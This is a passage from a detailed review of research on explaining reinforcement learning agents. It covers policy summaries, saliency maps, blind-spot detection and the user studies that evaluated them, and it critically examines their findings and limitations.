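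An importance-based summary can still include a blind spot by accident, since the state might score highly because the white vehicle is at a busy junction. But most vehicles that look like this are ordinary cars, so the clip will probably show one of those, and the agent will appear to drive well. If the developers record the clips in the training simulator, no ambulance can appear. This argument holds only if the agent's whole input is the same for both vehicles. An agent that receives several past video frames might be able to distinguish them by how they moved.

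The simulated oracle in the 2018 experiments also uses a gap in Q-values. It subtracts the Q-value of the action the agent chose from the best Q-value available in the real situation. This finds the errors because the Q-values come from an observer with full information. Outside a game, developers rarely have such Q-values, so they must build the map from a limited number of human judgements.

### Naming what the agent cannot perceive

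A local explanation of the ambulance mistake could be entirely faithful and still mislead. A saliency map might highlight the white vehicle, and the Q-values would show that the agent expected more reward from driving on. A reader who can see that the vehicle is an ambulance might conclude that the agent recognised it and ignored it. She needs to know that the agent has no input that identifies ambulances, but the agent can't report this and the blind-spot map doesn't show it. In I-Connect007's *Identifying Artificial Intelligence 'Blind Spots'*, Ramakrishnan says the system notes that it did something wrong, "but it doesn't know why".

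*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) is one of two later papers that try to find the missing feature. It uses human demonstrations to identify features that people rely on and the agent lacks, then models the blind spots of both to decide whether the person or the agent should be in control.

In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) start with an observer who knows the true situation, the best policy and when errors occurred. For each set of features the agent might be unable to perceive, their model calculates how likely the observed actions would be. It treats the agent as assuming something in place of those features and otherwise acting well, apart from random slips. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into a probability for each set.

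In one test, an agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but could not perceive colour. After 100 observations, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 70%. It also estimated that the agent acted as if the object were green about 80% of the time. Together, these results come close to the explanation a reader needs, which is that the agent couldn't see the colour and usually treated the object as green. The model was less successful at separating blindness from random slips, whose rate it estimated at 40% when the true rate was 10%.

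The researchers also tested people, who cooked from memory in a mock kitchen where the salt and sugar looked identical. About 30% of the time, the model identified exactly which ingredient locations a person had confused, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. But the model can only identify features the observer has already listed, so it won't find a hazard nobody has thought of.

### A summary built from a blind-spot map

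A developer could combine these pieces by collecting corrections for the driving agent and using them to train a blind-spot map. She would then rank states by the probability of a blind spot multiplied by the severity of a mistake. She would get the severity from the oracle, because the agent's Q-values don't include it. A similarity check like the one in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would keep five similar ambulance scenes from filling the summary.

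For each chosen state, the summary shows two clips side by side, one where the agent's action was fine and one where it wasn't. The map contains only the states the agent perceives, so the developer must keep recordings of the real situations to make these pairs. A caption could give the agent's behaviour, the reason for the mistake and how often the dangerous case occurs: "The agent receives the same input in both clips and keeps driving. It has no input that identifies ambulances. Of 2,000 vehicles that looked like this, three were ambulances."

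The map would also make mistakes. If its F1 score were 0.52, as for corrections in Catcher, and it had as many misses as false alarms, about half of the states it flagged would be safe, so the developer would need to confirm each blind spot before showing it. She would have no pair of clips for a flagged state that nobody had checked, and could only list it as suspected.

Nobody appears to have built or tested such a summary. *ASQ-IT* (2023) compares a query tool with HIGHLIGHTS for finding faults in driving agents, but its faulty agents favour the top lane or try to hit other cars. Those faults come from the agents' goals, so the agents' own Q-values can reflect them.

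The closest experiment is by Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They trained an agent to play Space Invaders without being able to see its own ship. It scored about as well as a normal agent, and people couldn't spot the flaw by watching it play. Sixty participants watched a full game by each agent and guessed which one was malfunctioning. They then saw ten states from each game, which an algorithm had chosen using the entropy of the agent's policy. Each state came with a counterfactual, a changed version of the scene in which the agent would have acted differently.

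For half of the participants, a neural network generated the changed scenes. The share who picked out the flawed agent rose from 57% to 90%, and the share who also named the ship as the problem rose from none to 60%. The ship's position never changed in the scenes generated for the flawed agent. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) observes that when an object never changes while others often do, this shows viewers that the agent ignores it. The other participants saw the most similar recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently. These frames often differed greatly from the original, and sometimes the ship was in a different position. The share who picked out the flawed agent fell from 63% to 47%, though the drop was not statistically significant, and only 17% named the flaw, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

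So local explanations attached to a handful of selected states can reveal a missing feature. But participants knew that one agent had a malfunction and chose its cause from a list of four objects. Before answering again, they saw a chart that tallied their own judgements of what each agent paid attention to, and several said it influenced them. The study doesn't separate the effect of the chart from that of the counterfactuals. It also tested whether people could identify what the agent couldn't perceive, which is not quite the same as finding blind spots. An agent that plays well without seeing its ship may seldom take an unacceptable action because of what it can't see.

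### Searching for failures in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods mostly search for failures whether or not the agent lacked information. *Gimitest* (2026) is a testing tool that varies the conditions a trained agent faces. In LunarLander, its random tests showed that one agent was especially unsafe when something pushed the spacecraft down and to the right. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) used up to 100,000 test cases per agent and found that many failures formed compact blocks, while others were scattered. Similar blocks appeared in agents that had learned the same task with different algorithms. A summary could represent a block with one clip and a description of its boundaries, but scattered failures would be much harder to condense.

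These searches can only vary what the simulator contains. A driving simulator without ambulances won't produce a failure involving one, however many tests the developers run.

Robotics researchers also collect failures from the policy's own runs. *FailPoint-X* (2026) gathered 1,805 candidate failures in simulation and saved the simulator's state, so that a person can take over at the same point. Saving states this way would help with the paired clips, because a developer could restore a scene and change only the feature that the agent can't perceive. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that looks for erratic actions and for a lack of progress on the task. It detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them. It would probably miss a car that drives steadily past an ambulance, because the car is moving smoothly and making progress.

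*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) comes closest to a summary of failures, which it builds from local explanations. A model that can interpret images looks at frames from around each failure and proposes a cause. A language model then groups the causes into named categories, each with a description, examples and a frequency. For robots doing kitchen tasks, the researchers used a language model to judge whether the proposed causes agreed with expert labels. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the experts in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones. The categories are therefore based partly on wrong explanations, and a reader could not tell this from the category names.

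The frequencies are shares of the recorded failures, so they don't measure how often the robot fails. The method also needs someone or something to recognise each failure first, so a car's failure to pull over for an ambulance might never be logged if the car hits nothing.

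## First proposals to explain the examples in a summary (2016 to 2019)

The idea of building a summary from explanations of single cases is older than these failure reports. It was first developed in research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as documents or photographs into categories. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents a method that shows people a few of a classifier's decisions, with the reasons for each, to help them decide whether to trust the classifier as a whole.

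### Picking examples by their explanations

The reasons come from LIME, which explains one classification at a time. To explain why a classifier labelled a message "atheism", LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with random words removed and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of words to these outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The words with the largest weights form the explanation.

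A second algorithm, SP-LIME, chooses which explained examples to show to someone who has time for only a few. It runs LIME on every example in a collection and gives each word an importance score:

I(j) = √( Σ W(i, j) )

Here W(i, j) is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of document i, and the sum is over all documents. Words that explain many documents therefore score highly. The coverage of a set of documents is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME repeatedly adds the document that increases coverage most. The resulting set may not be the best one, but its coverage is always at least 63% of the maximum.

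Suppose there are ten documents and every weight is 1. The word "posting" appears in nine explanations, "host" in four of those nine, and "faith" only in the tenth. The words' importance scores are 3, 2 and 1. SP-LIME first picks a document whose explanation contains both "posting" and "host", for a coverage of 5. A second document like it would add nothing, so SP-LIME picks the "faith" document next. The reader sees two reasons but can't tell that one applied to nine documents and the other to one, a weakness shared by clips chosen for diversity.

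Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME on two classifiers that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The first correctly classified 94.0% of test messages from the same source, but only 57.3% of web pages from elsewhere, because it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". The second, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Groups of 100 people saw six documents, each with up to six explanatory words, and guessed which classifier would do better in the real world. When the documents were chosen at random, 75% guessed correctly, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021). People did considerably better when SP-LIME chose the documents. Everyone saw explanations, so the comparison measures the benefit of choosing examples well.

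Another of their experiments kept the examples the same and added explanations. The researchers deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its classifications, including two mistakes, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Seeing the pictures twice may have caused some of this change, since no comparison group saw them twice without explanations.

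### A framework for summarising agents

In their 2019 paper, Amir and colleagues argue that SP-LIME doesn't apply to agents that act over time. An agent's action affects the states it will face later, whereas classifying one document doesn't change the next. SP-LIME doesn't account for rewards or for how actions lead from one state to another.

A developer could still treat a policy as a classifier that sorts states into actions, and run SP-LIME on it. The chosen examples would cover the features behind the agent's decisions, but SP-LIME would not prioritise a choice between braking and crashing over a choice between two equally good lanes. The objection therefore applies most strongly to SP-LIME's choice of examples, and it doesn't rule out explaining examples selected in some other way.

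Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, had already divided the task of summarising an agent into three parts, which the 2019 paper develops using the example of search-and-rescue robots:

- State extraction chooses the situations to show. Besides scores based on Q-values, they suggest asking people to program their own agents for the task and looking for situations that the programs treat differently.
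- State representation turns the agent's internal data into terms that a person can understand. A rescue robot's sensor readings might become a map with the likelihood of collapse in each area.
- The interface presents the summary and lets the user explore further, for example by asking for the riskiest situations or describing a new one. Video may suit a physical robot, while charts or text may suit an investment adviser.

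A state representation is harder to choose well when a summary also gives reasons. A map may be enough to show where a robot goes, but an explanation based on the map could be unfaithful if the robot turned back because of a sensor reading that the map leaves out.

The 2018 paper treats explanations of individual decisions as complementary to summaries, and the 2019 paper suggests including them in summaries but gives no details. Both papers warn that designers must give enough context about each state without overwhelming people with unimportant details. Explaining every example would add to the amount people have to take in.

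The 2019 paper also proposes ways to evaluate summaries. In addition to testing predictions and confidence, researchers could measure how well people understand the agent's goals, work alongside it, judge which of several agents will perform best and identify blind spots. They could also measure the mental effort of using the summary (cognitive load) with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, frustration and similar burdens.

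Amir and colleagues suggest that showing important states might be best for finding blind spots. They don't define "blind spot", and the suggestion works only for weaknesses that affect the agent's Q-values. None of their measures tests whether a reader knows why the agent took a particular action. Researchers could use all of them and still not notice that the explanations in a summary had misled people.

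### Choosing examples that reveal the policy

Another way to select examples is to ask which ones would allow a learner to work out the rest of the agent's behaviour. This is a form of machine teaching, in which a program chooses examples to teach something specific to a particular kind of learner. The aim is to choose a set T of k state-action pairs that maximises

similarity( π̂(T, M), π* )

where π* is the agent's policy, M is a model of how the learner generalises, and π̂(T, M) is the policy that such a learner would reconstruct from the examples.

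Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, assumed that people do something like inverse reinforcement learning, inferring from an agent's actions which rewards it is pursuing and then working out what it would do elsewhere to obtain them. They allowed for this inference being inexact, and in a driving study some of their models of inexact inference produced examples that helped people anticipate what the car would do in new situations.

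For instance, suppose a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid a puddle. A viewer can infer that it considers the puddle at least as bad as two steps. If it then crosses a puddle to save six steps, the cost of a puddle must be no more than six steps. A clip with a four-step detour would narrow the range further, while another two-step detour would add nothing. Formally, each action a shown in state s gives a condition for every alternative a′:

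w · [ μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′) ] ≥ 0

The vector μ contains the amount of each feature, such as steps and puddles, that the agent expects to encounter after an action, with later encounters discounted. The weights w are the rewards for those features. The algorithm looks for a small set of clips that rules out all weights under which the agent's policy would not be optimal.

A reader who learned the right weights could predict the agent's actions and explain them. But inferring the weights from its actions assumes that the agent chooses the actions that maximise its rewards. If a car drives past an ambulance because it can't recognise one, the reader may conclude that the car's rewards give little weight to ambulances.

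Imitation learning is simpler because the learner predicts an action from what the agent did in similar states, without considering the agent's goals. A program can select examples for this kind of learner by repeatedly adding the state that most reduces prediction errors in the states left out.

### How people generalised from the examples

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested whether a summary has to suit the learner's way of generalising. They used a grid of coloured squares, a small version of Pac-Man, and an HIV treatment simulator with six measurements and two drugs. For each, they made summaries for an imitation learner and an inverse reinforcement learner, then tested each learner on both kinds of summary.

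The programs usually reconstructed the policy much better from summaries made for them, but in Pac-Man the inverse reinforcement learner did about as well with the summary made for the imitation learner. When each program used the summary made for it, the imitation learner was more accurate in Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, and the inverse reinforcement learner was more accurate in the grid.

The researchers then recruited 147 people for the HIV and grid tasks. Each person saw one summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares their accuracy with the programs' accuracy on the same questions.

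| Who predicted, and from which summary | HIV simulator | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, summary made for that program | 67–78% | 78–100% |
| Programs, summary made for the other program | 33% | 11–22% |
| People, summary made for imitation | 45% | 38% |
| People, summary made for inverse reinforcement learning | 33% | 37% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of people described comparing the new patient with similar ones, and only one person described inferring the treatment's goals. The imitation summary helped significantly, but people gave only about one more correct answer out of nine. This gain may also have come from variety, since the imitation summary showed 12 separate states while the other showed four runs of three consecutive states.

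In the grid task, 27% of people described inferring the agent's goals, such as reaching blue squares, and 15% described imitation. The other answers were too vague to classify. People who inferred goals were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who imitated. Inferring goals may not have caused the better results, because people chose their own approach and the more capable participants may have chosen that one. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though the instructions said it responded only to colour.

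These results make it hard to design one summary for everyone. Two people can see the same accurate examples and reach different conclusions about the agent, and neither program predicted people's accuracy well. Explanations might also change how readers generalise. For example, if a summary relies on readers comparing similar patients, adding the agent's expected rewards might encourage them to think about its goals instead.

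Later researchers have often still assumed that people infer rewards, as in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026). *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites evidence that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany its numerical reward function. Letting people choose some of the examples may also help. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) describes a 2022 study by Qian and Unhelkar in which combining examples chosen by the program with examples chosen by people worked best.

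Lage and colleagues ended their paper by proposing that researchers combine these methods with importance scores, blind-spot detection and explanations of specific actions. They wanted summaries that would both show the agent's overall behaviour and explain its individual decisions.

### Explaining fourteen decisions

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) came close to testing this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, although they didn't call their material a summary. They explained 14 of an agent's decisions one at a time, then asked people to describe how the agent worked in general.

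The 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, watched an agent control a tank surrounded by four objects, such as forts, cities and other tanks, some friendly and some hostile. At each decision, the agent had to attack one of the four objects. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. Reward bars show the parts of a decomposed Q-value. Participants predicted each action before seeing it and any explanation.

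The researchers gave each final description 25 points for each of four basic ideas it included, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, and made small additions or deductions for other details. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both saliency maps and reward bars to score significantly higher than people who saw no explanation. This doesn't show that both together were better than reward bars alone. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

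Reward bars also helped some people notice a flaw in the agent. It predicted large penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Only eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen reward bars. The researchers also credit saliency maps with helping people see that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps, but about half of all participants had seen them, so the difference could easily be chance.

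Better descriptions didn't consistently lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions and showed no sign of improving over the session. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Some people who had both explanations tried to use everything they had seen, while one person who had neither correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health.

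*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) added results from the NASA-TLX questionnaire. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. People who saw both explanations felt more time pressure than the researchers expected from adding the two separate effects. They ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. However, they had up to four times as many saliency maps to look at as the saliency-only group, so the extra pressure may have come from the amount of material as well as from combining two kinds of explanation.

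The explanations changed what people paid attention to. Participants who saw reward bars often predicted an action by imagining what its bars would look like. Those who saw only reward bars referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group.

The researchers chose the 14 decisions by hand. They wanted every type of object to appear at least once, and they wanted some similar situations that differed in details such as health. The 2020 paper says that participants could see every state because there were only 14, but those were only the states in the study, and the agent had trained on 30,000 games. In selecting the 14, the researchers were choosing how to represent the whole policy. Every group saw the same ones, so the study can't show how much the selection affected people's descriptions.

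The choice of decisions could affect what participants concluded about enemy tanks. The agent ignored a tank unless it was the only enemy. Three of the 14 decisions included an enemy tank. It was the only enemy in the third decision, but there were other enemies in the fourth and seventh. Without the fourth and seventh, participants could have read an accurate explanation of every remaining decision and still concluded that the agent generally attacks enemy tanks.

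## Saliency maps laid over a video summary (2020 to 2021)

Unlike Anderson and colleagues, Huber and colleagues varied both which states participants saw and whether they saw explanations. In their paper, submitted in 2020 and published in 2021, they described the work as the first user study to combine summaries with local explanations for reinforcement learning agents. Some participants watched clips of important states and others watched clips drawn at random. Half of each group also saw saliency maps on the clips.

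### From a Q-value to a heat map

One way to make a saliency map is to alter part of the image and measure how much the agent's output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a method that does this by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time. Huber and colleagues instead used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the agent's neural network without altering the image.

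The network has five layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the layer below by learned weights and adds up the results. The top layer produces one Q-value for each of the nine actions. To explain a move to the right, LRP divides the Q-value of "right" among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed. Each unit's share is called its relevance. LRP then divides that share among the units below it in the same way, and continues until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same throughout, so if the Q-value was 20, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to 20.

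The picture depends heavily on the rule for dividing the relevance. A common choice is the z⁺ rule:

share of unit j = R × max(0, wⱼaⱼ) / Σ max(0, wᵢaᵢ)

R is the relevance of the unit above, aⱼ is the output of unit j, and wⱼ is the weight on the connection between them. The sum covers all the units that feed into the unit above. Units with a negative contribution get no relevance, because Huber and colleagues wanted to find evidence for an action. The map can therefore leave out things that matter to a reader. If a ghost on the right made the agent turn left mainly by lowering the Q-value of "right", a map for "left" may barely highlight the ghost.

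In the Atari game Ms. Pacman (which the researchers call Pacman), the z⁺ rule highlighted almost every object on the screen, so they used their own argmax variant. It passes all of a unit's relevance to the unit below that contributed most. The table gives an invented example for a unit with a relevance of 10.

| Unit below | Contribution | Share under the z⁺ rule | Share under the argmax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
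| A | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | −4 | 0 | 0 |

They applied the argmax rule only between the convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. They kept the z⁺ rule for the other layers and for the last step down to the pixels, where the argmax rule would have left just a few scattered points.

On one Pacman screen, the z⁺ map for a decision covers a huge area of the maze, while the argmax map for the same decision by the same agent covers little more than the area around Pacman. The researchers preferred the argmax map because it is easier to understand, but that doesn't make it more faithful.

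### Green highlights on moving clips

The agent receives the last four frames of the game, chooses an action and repeats it for the next four frames. Each decision therefore has its own map. Huber and colleagues scaled each map so that its lowest value was 0 and its highest was 1, then added it to the green channel of the video. Because each map was scaled separately, a viewer can't compare brightness between decisions.

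The researchers faded between saliency maps because switching abruptly would have made the video flicker. Only every fourth frame shows an actual map, and the three in between show blends that don't explain any decision. The videos ran at 30 frames per second, so viewers saw a new map seven or eight times a second.

Each summary had five clips of about three seconds, each showing a selected state with the ten states before it and the ten after. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected the important states, scoring each by the gap between its best and second-best Q-values. The frequency-based summaries used ten different random selections, so that a single unusual draw wouldn't decide the result.

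### Four groups and two tasks

The researchers recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into four groups of 33 or 34. Everyone read the rules of the game, played it and passed a quiz. The two groups with saliency maps also read a short explanation of the maps and had to pass a quiz about them.

The participants judged three agents, each trained for five million steps with a different reward. The regular agent's reward was the increase in the game score. The power-pill agent received a reward only for eating power pills, the paper's name for power pellets. The fear-ghosts agent had the same reward as the regular one, plus a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

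In the first task, participants watched a summary of each agent and described its strategy in writing. They also chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to the strategy, from Pacman, power pills, normal pills, ghosts, blue (edible) ghosts and cherries. Two of the researchers had written the answer key in advance. Participants gained one point for each correct object and lost half a point or a full point for each incorrect one. For the power-pill agent, Pacman and power pills were correct, and participants lost a full point for each other object they chose.

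In the second task, which Amir and Amir had also used, participants chose the better of two agents from their summaries, for all three pairs. They again earned ten cents per correct answer. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average game score over 10,000 recorded steps. Before analysing the results, the researchers removed people who hadn't watched enough of the videos, five from the first task and 11 from the second.

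### What the states and the maps each added

The paper reports some of the comparison results as the number correct out of three and others as a fraction. The table converts them all to percentages, and guessing would give 50%. The object score is the total for all three agents.

| Summary | Object score | Correct choices between agents | Satisfaction after the first task (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
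| Frequency-based | 1.5 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Frequency-based, with maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Important states | 2.5 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Important states, with maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Choosing important states for the summary improved the object score both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). It also helped people choose the better agent when there were no maps (p = 0.014), but the gain from 65% to 71% with maps was not significant.

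The maps had no significant effect on anything the researchers tested. The result closest to significance was in the comparison task, where people who saw frequency-based summaries chose correctly 65% of the time with maps and 54% without (p = 0.062). Among people who saw important states, the difference in scores for written descriptions was also close to significant, with an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). The effect size for this second result implies that a randomly chosen participant with maps would outscore one without them about 60% of the time.

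Both p-values come from tests for improvement only, which makes a possible harm easy to miss. With frequency-based summaries, adding maps cut the object score by about half, from 1.5 to 0.73. The paper reports this as p = 0.965, meaning no sign of improvement. A test for harm would have given a p-value of about 0.04, which is stronger evidence than either result in the maps' favour. However, the researchers hadn't predicted any harm, and the finding could be due to chance.

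The researchers ran nine tests of whether maps improved scores or satisfaction, and two gave a p-value below 0.1. Even if maps made no difference, about one of the nine would be expected to give a p-value that low by chance.

### Credit for describing the highlights

According to Huber and colleagues, the written descriptions improved mainly because people with maps noticed that the agent paid most attention to the area around Pacman, where the green highlights were. The answer key gave a point for this observation for each agent, so a participant could earn three points by describing the highlights.

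The key therefore depended on the maps being right. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet establish the true basis of these agents' decisions. The higher scores suggest that some people remembered where the maps were green, but don't show that they had learned something true about the agents.

The maps didn't help people identify what each agent was trying to achieve, such as eating power pills. People learned this from the clips of important states. Huber and colleagues suggest that the agents may not attend directly to the objects they are pursuing. Another possible explanation is that the argmax rule, which removes most objects from the map, removed these too.

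### Why the maps may have added so little

Most participants seem to have made little use of the maps. In the first task, fewer than a third of the justifications that the map groups gave for their answers mentioned the green highlighting. These participants mentioned it even less when comparing agents, which makes it harder to attribute the near-significant gain in that task to the maps.

The video's speed was probably one obstacle. Huber and colleagues' participants had to follow Pacman, the ghosts and a shifting green patch at once, whereas Anderson and colleagues' dealt with one decision at a time. Huber and colleagues' participants could pause the video, but one still complained that the green area "needed to be bigger or more prominent". Huber and colleagues planned a later system that would show maps only on request.

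People also had little training in reading the maps. A quiz can check that they know what green means without teaching them how to interpret it. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its attention was spread widely, because it seemed to be considering more information. The agent's attention was actually spread out because it hadn't learned what was important. One participant in the main study wasn't sure whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around more or one that focused on a small area.

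Earlier studies of image classifiers had found small benefits from saliency maps. Huber and colleagues think those maps are easier to interpret than saliency maps for an agent. Seeing that a classifier relied on the snow behind a wolf gives a viewer most of the explanation, but a viewer who sees a highlighted corridor in Pacman still has to work out how it affects the agent's next move and everything the agent does afterwards.

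Experience with AI might help with this. Nineteen participants had taken an AI course or done AI research, and 17 of them remained in the comparison task. Those who saw maps chose correctly 75% of the time with frequency-based states and 83% with important states, compared with 53% for those who saw important states without maps. But each group had four or five people, so one different answer would have changed a group's score by seven or eight percentage points. The researchers didn't run a significance test on these results, which are at most a reason to repeat the study with experts.

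### Maps that hardly depend on the action

The maps may also have been poor explanations of individual actions. Huber and colleagues ran sanity checks, which replace a network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change as the weights are replaced. Across 1,000 states, the maps depended on the learned weights overall, but not enough on those in the last two layers. Those layers turn what the network has detected on the screen into separate Q-values for the nine actions. A map for "left" can therefore look much like a map for "right" in the same state.

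*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes an ambiguity that may add to the problem. A Q-value combines how good the current state is with how good the action is. If the Q-value of "left" is 50 and that of "right" is 49, LRP distributes the full 50 among the pixels, even though the agent prefers "left" by only one point. Most of the relevance would then show why the agent expects to do well from this state, whichever action it takes. A viewer who wants to know why the agent went left could easily mistake the highlighted objects for the reason.

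### Do the results support combining the two?

Huber and colleagues conclude that their results support combining summaries with local explanations, because the group that saw both scored highest. This group did come first on the object score and in the comparison task, but it beat people who saw important states without maps by only 0.05 points and one percentage point, respectively. It was also slightly less satisfied than they were.

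To be worth adding, the saliency maps have to improve on the summary alone. The only sizeable gain was in the written descriptions, but it was not statistically significant, and the answer key favoured people who had seen the maps. The study gives good evidence for choosing the states carefully but leaves the value of adding maps uncertain. With about 33 people in each group, it could have missed a modest benefit.

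The researchers make a stronger case that, in tests of local explanations, the choice of which states to explain can affect the results as much as the explanations do. A researcher who tested these maps only on randomly chosen states would have seen people do worse at identifying the important objects, while one who used only important states would have seen almost no change.

Participants described the agent's general strategy or judged whether it played better than another agent. Neither task required them to explain a single decision, such as why the agent turned left instead of going up, although that is the usual purpose of a saliency map. The study therefore tested whether local explanations improve a summary, but not whether people who see both understand the agent's individual choices.

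It also encouraged people to generalise from single explanations. A participant who wrote that an agent focuses on its surroundings was generalising about all its behaviour from the hundred or so decisions in five short clips, and this counted as correct under the answer key. The researchers could have tested whether people had generalised too far by asking about a state, not shown in the clips, in which the agent responded to something on the other side of the maze.

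### What readers infer from a map

Researchers had already criticised the gap between what a saliency map shows and what people conclude from it. Saulières counts 32 works that explain agents with saliency maps, most of them tested on Atari games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 had further experimental evidence.

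Atrey and colleagues then tested some plausible claims. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks, and can score quickly by making a tunnel through them. A saliency map that highlights the tunnel suggests that the agent has learned to aim for it. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. The highlight on the tunnel weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. The agent's response seemed to depend on where the tunnel was.

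In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pacman, the maps often highlighted the displayed score. The researchers altered this score display in four ways, such as freezing it or resetting it at irregular intervals. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the intensity of the highlight hardly changed, so almost identical maps could accompany quite different behaviour.

These experiments cast more doubt on people's interpretations of the maps than on the maps themselves. The Breakout agent may well have responded to the highlighted pixels without learning any general rule about tunnels. But a reader of a summary sees only the map and the behaviour, so even a faithful map can mislead her, as in the ambulance example. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing the game.

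### Checking maps without human readers

The benchmark by Huber and colleagues tests whether the pixels a map ranks highest affect the agent. It starts with a fully obscured screen and uncovers a few pixels at a time, beginning with those the map marks as most relevant. The more faithful the map, the faster the agent's original output should return. The researchers tested five saliency methods that work by altering the image, using 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. They argue that user studies alone might measure only how convincing a map looks.

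They separately measured the Q-value, which indicates how good the agent considers the state, and how strongly the agent prefers the chosen action. The methods performed quite differently on the two, so a map could be a good guide to why the agent expects a high score but a poor guide to why it turned left.

The benchmark also suggests caution when checking maps on the clips in a summary, since those clips may not be representative. To tune the methods, the researchers looked for ten states on which different settings would rank in the same order as on all 1,000. States selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV worked well only when the algorithm required them to be very diverse. With a weaker requirement, they were less representative than states chosen at random.

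### From single maps to averages

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that inspecting a few maps by eye encourages people to make up stories. Instead, they add up the relevance that LRP assigns to each object and average it over 50 states. The resulting profile shows, for example, how an agent's attention in Breakout is divided among the ball, the paddle and the bricks.

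They compared agents trained with four algorithms. By the end of training, about 60% of the relevance fell on the bricks for the two that learn Q-values (DQN and QR-DQN), compared with about 20% for the two that train a policy directly (A2C and PPO). When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of their reward, while the other agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and a wall, which none of the agents relied on much according to the profiles, had little effect on any of them. Three other ways of computing saliency also showed that the DQN and QR-DQN agents relied heavily on the bricks.

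This is good evidence that saliency maps can reveal what an agent relies on, because changing the game confirmed what the profiles suggested. But the evidence is for averages over many states, and any one map could still be misleading. Beylier and colleagues used a more conventional form of LRP, so their results don't validate the argmax variant. Their method requires someone to define the objects in advance, and it can miss relationships such as the distance between two objects.

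A profile of this kind is a summary built from local explanations. "This agent relies heavily on the bricks" describes the agent in general, so it would be a mistake to use it to explain a particular move of the paddle. Beylier and colleagues didn't test whether people would make this mistake, because their study had no human participants.

### Later tests of usefulness and faithfulness

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to identify the goals of Ms. Pacman agents. Each agent had learned to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw an explanation and chose one of the four.

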